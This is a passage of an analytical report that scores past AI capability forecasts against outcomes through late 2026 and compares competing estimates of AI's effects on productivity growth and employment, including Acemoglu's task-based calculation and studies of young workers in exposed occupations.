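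LEAP did much better on a similar question. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Brier penalty for that forecast is only 0.16. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports 81 percent for the most optimistic quarter of experts and 30 percent for the least optimistic quarter, whose penalty is 0.49.

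Part of the difference comes from the wording, since it is easier to "substantially help" solve a problem than to solve it outright. The LEAP experts had also seen more of 2025. Even so, a reader of the "60 percent by 2040" forecast would have been far better prepared for November 2026 than a reader of the "2054" forecast.

### Todd's score for his own forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Many readers thought he had fallen for company hype. When he reviewed the article in October 2026, he judged that about three of its informal predictions were on track and that progress had been faster than predicted on three or four others.

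He also joined LEAP in August 2025 and gave formal forecasts. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. That month, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version of the test's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent.

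Todd forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro would be 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average. By his account, the best score was 53 percent at the end of 2025. His forecast of six hours for METR's 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 looked about right in October. He had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

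Todd counts five formal forecasts with ranges. Three fell inside his range and two were much too slow. He concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over those 18 months, superforecasters and the general public most of all.

That is probably right, but scoring forecasts early reveals the ones that were too low before the ones that were too high. The best score on a test can only go up. If someone forecasts 32 percent by December and AI reaches 94 percent in September, the forecast has already failed, but a forecast of 99 percent can't be marked wrong until the year ends. Todd's own list may include a forecast that was too high, since he expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 and thinks this may turn out to be an overestimate. Early scoring can't explain the enormous gap on FrontierMath, but it could make a mixed record look one-sided.

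### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in 2027 and improves itself into superintelligence within the year. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. Many readers saw the story as an extreme example of a bold forecast. Unlike most bold forecasts, it also contained dozens of numbers and statements that can be checked.

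*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the actual rate of progress on each measured quantity with the rate in the AI 2027 scenario. A result of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In February 2026 the combined figure was about 0.65. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed 21 months after publication would happen after about 32 months ($21/0.65$), and the takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

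The parts varied a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had AI rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, which contained an error.
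- The scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up well, including AI agents that impressed in demonstrations and bungled ordinary errands.

The combined figure depends on how the graders average. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. In July they revised their figure to about 0.75 as more data came in. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 0.7 to 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Removing a prediction that missed badly, such as the one for SWE-bench Verified, raises the average even if AI progress has not changed.

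The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this had not happened, and that a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI had not moved. The writers graded their own work, but they reported these misses openly, and a score of 0.7 is impressive for a story that many people had dismissed as science fiction. The score doesn't show that the rest will happen on a slower schedule, because the later chapters depend on AI speeding up AI research, and a company's revenue in 2025 is weak evidence about that.

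### The authors' changing dates

The group's own forecast dates moved later and then earlier. Its December 2025 update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August his median was November 2027.

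The ranges were much wider than these dates suggest. In August, Lifland's median date for automated coding was January 2030, with a 10 percent chance that it would come by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070. By then, all three authors were forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 ($2^{0.8}$ is about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. All of these forecasters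 now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The evidence for such a large change is thin in places. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

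A forecaster should adjust a surprising measurement with a wide margin of error part of the way back toward the earlier estimate, as Kahneman and Tversky adjust an editor's sales forecast toward the average for similar books. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier model's best guess was 1.3, the new measurement is 1.7, and the measurement deserves half the weight. The revised estimate is then 1.5. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, and those runs gave a median of February 2027 for the automated researcher. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

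A different objection, from Tadepalli (2026) in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is that METR's report shouldn't much change the views of people who expect AGI late. The report studied the automation of AI research, which these people often accept is coming. They doubt the next step, because AI might still have to collect data from the world to master other kinds of work, and the report has no evidence on that. The objection seems right, and it applies far more to the 35 to 65 percent estimate than to the forecast about research.

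### Company leaders' deadlines

Todd found that only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and "only a little". His rule of thumb is that what they promise within six months tends to arrive in six to eighteen months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, is harsher. It marks as missed the predictions by Dario Amodei that AI would write 90 percent of code, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. But the tracker logs "the loudest public predictions", which are probably less accurate than average. It also marks a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never does, while Todd gives credit for being close.

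A labour minister who relied on the AI leaders' dates would have acted too early, but dismissing their forecasts because the dates slipped would have left the minister unprepared. Todd's rule fits the record partly because he derived it from that record, so it needs testing on new predictions. Mustafa Suleyman forecast that most office tasks would be automated within 12 to 18 months. Applying the rule triples the upper end, which gives 12 to 54 months, or February 2027 to August 2030. Even that range may be too early, because the rule comes mostly from forecasts of capability, and Suleyman's was partly about deployment.

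### Forecasts still open

None of the AGI forecasts has been scored yet. Several of the dates below come from *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which warns that definitions vary. Anthropic's prediction is about what it calls "powerful AI". In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research credits the company with making a prediction at all but wishes it had been more precise and had included intermediate milestones. The group considered the prediction unlikely to come true.

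| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AGI | By the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | AGI "strikingly plausible" | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AGI, about 50% | By 2030 |
| Metaculus users | AGI, 50% | By 2033 |
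| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, median if before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | AGI, median if before 2100 | 2050 |

The settled forecasts are limited evidence for choosing among these AGI forecasts. The people who expected the most from AI in 2025 were closest on FrontierMath, and they also tend to expect AGI soonest. But their good record covers only 18 months and tests that can be marked automatically, and AGI is a much broader achievement. In 2030, the tournament's organisers will check a similar question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

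### Why so many forecasts were too low

Many forecasters expected AI progress to return to an older, slower trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days over its history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the older and faster trends. Cotra hedged similarly in January 2026.

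The LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026 look like the same error. The survey opened with a horizon of 1.5 hours and 255 days left in the year. Doubling every 210 days gives

$$1.5\times2^{255/210}\approx 3.5\text{ hours}$$

which is almost exactly what experts and superforecasters predicted. Doubling every 135 days gives 5.6 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. (This assumes that METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at the same rate, and the panelists may have reached their figure by another route.) Neither trend would have produced the jump to 3.1 hours by 8 May, though. Part of the miss came from a single unusually strong model.

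In 2022 forecasters also expected a trend in spending to break. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's for the yearly growth of spending on the largest training runs. The superforecasters expected 6 to 11 percent and the experts 6 to 20 percent, while Epoch expected 34 to 91 percent. Over three years, spending would rise by 37 percent if it grew 11 percent a year, and would reach about seven times its starting level if it grew 91 percent a year. Some participants argued that companies were cutting costs and that a shortage of data would keep models small. These inside-view arguments were sensible but turned out to be wrong.

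Forecasters also made errors by treating equal percentage-point gains as equal improvements. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large an improvement as one from 10 to 20 percent, rather than one from 10 to 12. The median LEAP expert forecast that scores on LiveCodeBench Pro would rise from 14 percent in 2026 to 33 percent in 2030, which is less than five points a year. Under that forecast, the odds of success would only triple over four years. If the odds doubled each year instead, the 2030 score would be 72 percent.

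For the open mathematics problems, the trouble was the comparison class. Six Millennium Prize Problems remained. At Davidson's rate for famous conjectures, about 1 in 170 per year, the chance that at least one would fall within two years was

$$1-\left(\frac{169}{170}\right)^{12}\approx 7\%$$

Todd's estimate was also 7 percent, though he doesn't say that he calculated it this way. He explains that he didn't expect FrontierMath to saturate so quickly and thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights. But someone who expected AI to make no difference would also have said about 7 percent, and the forecast was meant to estimate how much difference AI would make.

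### Whether base rates failed

Extending a trend and assuming no change both rely on base rates, so the record of 2022 to 2026 is evidence only against particular choices of base rate. Assuming no change produced very poor forecasts of results on AI tests. Using the long-run doubling time produced better forecasts, but they still underestimated the pace of progress. The recent doubling time, which anyone could have calculated beforehand, produced the most accurate forecasts.

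That choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. A forecaster who always prefers the faster, more recent trend will sometimes extrapolate a burst of progress that is about to end. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. Climate technology also fell short of everyone's forecasts in the tournament. In early 2025, a median forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one was defensible, provided the range was wide enough to include both.

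The very low probabilities are harder to defend. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025. To justify that figure, they would have needed to be nearly certain that progress would stay slow, in a field where nobody had a long record of predicting the pace correctly. A forecaster who gave fast progress even a one-in-four chance, and thought gold likely in that case, would have said more than 12 percent.

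Forecasters also had no data series to extrapolate for the Riemann hypothesis. FrontierMath scores rose steeply, but nobody knew which score, if any, would mean that AI could settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. A forecaster could have noticed that the record of human mathematicians was becoming a poor guide and raised the estimate well above 7 percent, but could not have used past frequencies to decide how far to raise it.

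### Benchmarks and paid work

Most of the scored questions concern tests with clear answers, and AI is unusually good at those. Companies can train a model by trial and error on any task that a computer can mark. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy and cheap to check, AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than those it can handle in METR's usual set. Its author had expected them to be about four times longer. The post also estimates that on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, AI can handle tasks only a half to a third as long as on METR's.

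In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap. Naam compared data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI with estimates of METR's 80 percent horizon for the same models. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the corresponding ratios were over 110. But Naam derived the METR horizons from a broader index of AI ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the latest models are hard to measure. Cotra notes that the human completion times for METR's longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

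A missed benchmark forecast probably overstates how far forecasters misjudged ordinary work. Testing AI on paid work is a better check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses real freelance projects and counts how often a judge would find the AI's result at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 percent.

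The odds of success on the freelance projects rose about 27-fold in thirteen months. A cautious analyst who had expected them to quadruple in that time would have forecast a success rate of 9 percent. The odds on FrontierMath, whose problems have neat answers, rose about 24-fold in the nine months to September 2026, so fast progress was not confined to tests of that kind.

AI performance on mathematics and freelance work still differs widely. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier but failed about four in five of the freelance projects. Freelance work is also easier to hand over than most jobs, because it comes with a written brief and ends when the client has the files. A firm that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a hundred such projects could expect about 41 acceptable results, and someone would have to check all hundred to find them.

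## Forecasts of growth and jobs compared with economic data

AI capabilities exceeded most forecasts between 2024 and 2026, but economic growth and employment did not. Some of Todd's capability forecasts were far too low, but he correctly expected no large effect on GDP or jobs by late 2026. Forecasts for the coming decades range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year to total growth of 30 percent a year. Much of the difference comes from which historical period the forecaster starts from.

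### How long earlier technologies took

According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, US GDP has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2 percent. Jet travel, computers and the internet all arrived in that period, and none of them changed the average for long. The simplest base-rate forecast for a new technology is therefore that growth will stay about the same. But the average already includes the benefits of new technologies, so AI could matter as much as computers did and still only keep productivity growth at 2 percent. A forecaster who adds AI's contribution on top of the average is assuming that everything else will contribute as much as before.

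Electricity is the best-known case of a slow start. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) gives David's figures. In 1900, about two decades after Edison's lamp, only 3 percent of US homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares reached half only in the 1920s, when productivity growth also picked up. Devine (1983) found that motors supplied about 78 percent of factory power by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

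In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a shaft that drove all the machines. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft, but gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines to suit the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners wanted to scrap a working plant, and training enough architects and engineers in the new designs took years. An accountancy firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every other step the same has done roughly what the first electrified factories did.

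The electricity analogy is much less useful for predicting when the gains will arrive. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use electricity's thirty-year lag and start counting in the 1990s, when machine learning began to displace hand-written rules, so the gains should arrive about now. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put them in the 2050s.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies arrived in each of 166 countries. They found that the technologies arrived an average of 45 years after invention, and that newer ones arrived faster. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Electricity took 49 years, personal computers 14, the internet 6 and fourth-generation mobile networks 2.

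If the trend that Fink and colleagues fitted continues to 2022, a technology invented that year would take about eight years to arrive. This estimate is rough, because their separate trends give ten years for rich countries and eight for poor ones, which would mean that poor countries get the technology first. The sample includes only technologies that eventually spread widely, so it can't be used to estimate how often promising ones fail to spread.

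More importantly, these lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, and productivity gains can come much later. The United States had a central power station by the early 1880s, but the productivity gains from electricity didn't come until the 1920s. People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. For AI, nearly all the delay is the time firms take to reorganise, which the falling average lags don't measure.

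### Acemoglu's calculation

The size of the gain has to be estimated separately from these lags. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used individual tasks to estimate the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. When changes are small, Hulten's theorem gives this gain as the share of the economy affected times the average cost saving there. If tasks that make up a tenth of the economy become 20 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 2 percent.

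Acemoglu needed four inputs:

- Tasks exposed to AI, meaning that it could do them or greatly speed them up, account for 19.9 percent of GDP. This comes from ratings of what language models could do in 2023.
- For 23 percent of those tasks, using AI will be worth the cost within ten years. The figure comes from a study of computer vision.
- AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task. This is the average of two trials, one with call-centre staff (14 percent) and one with people doing professional writing (40 percent).
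- Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks.

The first two inputs give the share of the economy affected, and the last two give the cost saving:

$$\underbrace{0.199\times0.23}_{4.6\%}\times\underbrace{0.27\times0.535}_{14.4\%}\approx0.66\%$$

That is the gain over a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. (Several later papers give the last input as 0.57, which makes the total 0.70 percent.) Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.53 percent. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that the trials mostly covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and that he expected smaller savings on work that depends more on context.

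### Higher estimates from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and got an answer about ten times as large. They put exposure at 60 percent, the share worth automating at 50 percent and the labour saving at 40 percent. Changing one input at a time raises Acemoglu's 0.70 percent to 2.1 percent for exposure, 1.5 percent for the share worth automating and 1.0 percent for the labour saving. Changing all three gives 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year.

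The 60 percent matters most and has the weakest support. It comes from a study of the abilities each occupation requires, and it is a share of jobs, not of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume that the two shares are similar. Their 50 percent is easier to defend because they let computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as those costs recently had. Acemoglu's 23 percent describes computer vision at the prices of the time, and he held it fixed for a decade. The 40 percent saving is based partly on a trial in which programmers finished a single small coding job much faster, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow.

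Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, made another version for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that estimates the effects of US policies. Arnon kept the 23 percent but doubled exposure to 40 percent, mostly because of a different reading of one table. The 2023 raters gave a score of 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half of each task, and he left this group out because he counted only tasks above half. Arnon used the original definition and included the group, which seems right. Arnon also allowed for gradual adoption and for labour savings that grow from 25 to 40 percent. The projected gain is 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, with the largest yearly boost, 0.2 points, in 2032.

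Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimated AI's effect sector by sector in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They considered three scenarios, in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, at the faster pace of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. They estimate that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the United States and Britain, where finance and professional services are large, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan.

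| Estimate | Exposed share | Share worth automating, or adopting | Saving or gain per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | TFP up 0.66% in ten years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | TFP up 1.5% by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | TFP up 6.8% in ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues (US) | Varies by sector | 30% to about 60% of firms by 2034 | 30% | Labour productivity up 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |

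The last row uses a different measure. Labour productivity is output per hour or per worker, and it rises faster than TFP because firms also invest in more equipment. An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated gains of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. Comparing an OECD labour productivity figure with Acemoglu's TFP figure therefore overstates the disagreement by about half. Even for labour productivity alone, the published forecasts that Haskel and Corrado cite range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year.

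### Inputs that are out of date

By late 2026, some of these inputs were out of date. The exposure ratings describe the language models of 2023, which could not have completed two in five freelance projects to a professional standard. Most of the trials behind the estimates of labour savings used models from 2024 or earlier. Adoption has also been faster than expected. Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years, but according to Todd, workers were already using it for 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of that use is casual and may save very little. Still, 4.6 percent now looks too low for 2034.

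*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updated the task savings and estimated a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years. The paper projected from its own trials with consultants, analysts and managers that AI would raise output on a task by 175 percent within a decade, and put that number into Acemoglu's formula. But the formula needs a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Raising output by 175 percent cuts the time needed for each task by about 64 percent, and using that figure gives a gain of about 7 percent. The calculation also leaves out the share of tasks for which AI is worth its cost. Including Acemoglu's estimate of that share, 23 percent, lowers the gain to 1.7 percent.

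Generous values for every input (60 percent of the economy exposed, 80 percent of that worth automating, and a 64 percent labour saving) give a productivity gain of about 17 percent over ten years, or 1.6 points a year, although Hulten's theorem is only approximate for changes this large. That is slightly more than the 1 to 1.5 points a year that Filippucci and colleagues estimate computers and the internet added to US labour productivity growth during the boom that began in the mid-1990s.

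It would be a very large effect, but far below 30 percent growth. The formula measures a single reduction in the cost of work that people already do, so it can't produce growth that keeps accelerating. The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but left out the most important ones, above all faster research. Its author thinks that even a modest change in how scientists use computing could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. Acemoglu's method is reasonable for office software that helps people with their current jobs, but it wasn't designed to estimate the effects of AI that replaces researchers.

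### The longer record of accelerating growth

Growth of 2 or 3 percent a year is quite recent. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.3 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 0.9 percent from 1820 to 1870 and 4.9 percent from 1950 to 1973. A forecaster who uses rich countries since 1947 as the reference class expects growth to continue at a similar rate, while one who uses the past few thousand years has some reason to expect another acceleration.

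A common explanation for the long acceleration is that more food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. The loop stopped working when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to extra people. AI that could do people's jobs might restart it, since an economy can spend its output on more chips and robots.

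Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the fullest case for explosive growth, meaning growth roughly ten times as fast as today's, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2024). Their first argument is about returns to scale. Suppose that doubling every input, including the people and machines that do research, multiplies output by 2.2, because the economy gets better ideas as well as more workers. If output pays for the new inputs, each doubling raises the growth rate by a tenth, and after ten doublings growth is 2.6 times as fast.

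They also argue that a workforce of machines could expand very quickly. To take invented numbers, suppose a machine that can do a person's job costs 50,000 dollars and earns 50,000 dollars a year after running costs. Owners who reinvest all the earnings can double the number of machines every year, whereas human workforces in rich countries grow by 1 percent a year at most. Finally, if firms automated most work within a few years, that alone would produce a burst of growth, even if the burst didn't last.

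The main objection is that some work will stay slow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises two versions, from Jones (2025) and from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in which the tasks that AI can't improve hold back both production and research. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and AI does eight of them for free. If all the freed workers move to the remaining two hours of work, output rises fivefold. After that, better AI adds nothing unless it can take over some of those two hours. A drug company could face this limit if AI designed its drugs in a day but the trials still took years.

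Bottlenecks of this kind limit how large the economy can get, but it could still reach that limit quickly. A fivefold rise over twenty years is growth of more than 8 percent a year, which no leading economy has ever sustained. So the dispute is about how much work AI can't do and how quickly that amount shrinks. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still concluded that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth.

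That seems right, because the historical evidence for it is thin. Estimates of output before 1800 are partly guesswork, most of the acceleration since then came from one event, and world growth has slowed since 1973. But the record of steady growth comes entirely from economies in which people did most of the work, so it is a poor guide to an economy in which they don't.

### Forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

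Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to find out how much of this dispute is about AI and how much is about economics. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed economists, people at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants gave conditional forecasts for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

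- Under slow progress, AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- Under moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does research in days that used to take years, and robots can help in any home or factory.

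On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The slow scenario already looks too slow for software, since by late 2026 AI could often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. It does not yet look too slow for robots.

The table gives median forecasts of annual US growth. Karger and colleagues combined the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts".

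| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

A forecast of 2.5 percent growth is somewhat optimistic. It is close to the 2.4 percent average from 2021 to 2025, but government and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0 percent for the next few years and 1.7 percent in the long run, largely because the population is ageing.

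The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent growth under rapid progress is more surprising. In that scenario, AI has been better than people at most work for fifteen years or more, yet growth is only one percentage point higher than in their overall forecast. That extra point would still make the economy about 25 percent larger by 2050. To explain their forecasts, economists mentioned the slow spread of electricity and personal computers, shortages of chips and energy, and the possibility of social unrest. They were also very unsure. The median economist gave a 10 percent chance of growth below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

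Economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 under rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million workers, to AI and most of the rest to ageing. The economists expected unemployment of 6 percent, compared with the 10 to 20 percent that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of. People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so a minister who watched only the unemployment rate could miss most of the change.

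Karger and colleagues then divided up the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 79 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and another 5 percent from uncertainty about which scenario would happen. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for 0.3 percent. They concluded that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. An earlier review by Tom Cunningham had concluded that economists disagreed about AI itself, rather than its economic effects.

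The 0.3 percent is consistent with wide disagreement among economists about AI. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability below 17 percent, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more, a gap of at least 43 points. But their median growth forecasts were 2.0 percent under slow progress and 2.6 percent under moderate progress, so moving 43 points of probability from one to the other changes expected growth by about a quarter of a percentage point. Forecasters who think AI hardly affects growth will make similar growth forecasts even when they disagree about AI.

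Karger and colleagues point out other limits. Two people can imagine quite different things under "rapid progress", which may explain some of the apparent disagreement about economics. The survey also showed past growth figures prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to them. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. The finding is still useful for the minister because it suggests that settling when AI will reach some level of ability would leave most of the economic question open.

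### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign so far that AI affects employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which uses records from a large US payroll company. After companies began to adopt generative AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations changed little.

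People can easily drop the word "relative" when they repeat this number. If employment of young people in other occupations had risen by 10 percent, a relative fall of 13 percent would mean that their employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 4 percent. The study therefore doesn't show that AI eliminated 13 percent of entry-level jobs. Nor does it show that AI reduced total employment, because some of the young people may have found other work.

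The comparison can detect fairly small shifts between groups of workers, and it controls for anything that affects a whole company equally. It can't easily separate the effects of AI from those of other changes that affect the same occupations at the same time. For example, US interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back.

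Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard checked this in Denmark, where researchers can link surveys about AI to official records of jobs and pay. They found a similar decline among young workers in exposed occupations. If AI were replacing junior staff, the decline should be largest in the firms that use it, but it was not closely related to whether an employer had adopted generative AI. In earlier work covering 25,000 workers, they ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2 percent.

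The comparison between firms that have adopted AI and firms that haven't is the best evidence against the AI explanation, but it isn't conclusive because it would miss or understate some effects. A firm might stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI because it expects to need fewer of them. A firm that uses AI well might take customers from one that doesn't, so that the jobs disappear at the second firm. Staff everywhere also use chatbots without being told to, so firms counted as non-adopters may be using AI too.

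Other US studies mostly find small changes. Karger and colleagues cite Davis (2026), who found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022. Wages there had not fallen, which is mildly reassuring because falling demand for workers would normally hold wages down. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable, but a measure that broad would only show a large change. Arnon found that employment in jobs AI could do entirely, which make up about 1 percent of employment, was 0.75 percent lower in 2024 than in 2021.

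Something appears to have reduced openings for young people in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is plausibly part of the cause. The minister could reasonably start collecting better data on junior hiring in accountancy now. The evidence does not yet support the claim that AI has caused unemployment. US unemployment stayed between 4 and 5 percent throughout 2025.

### Productivity and business adoption

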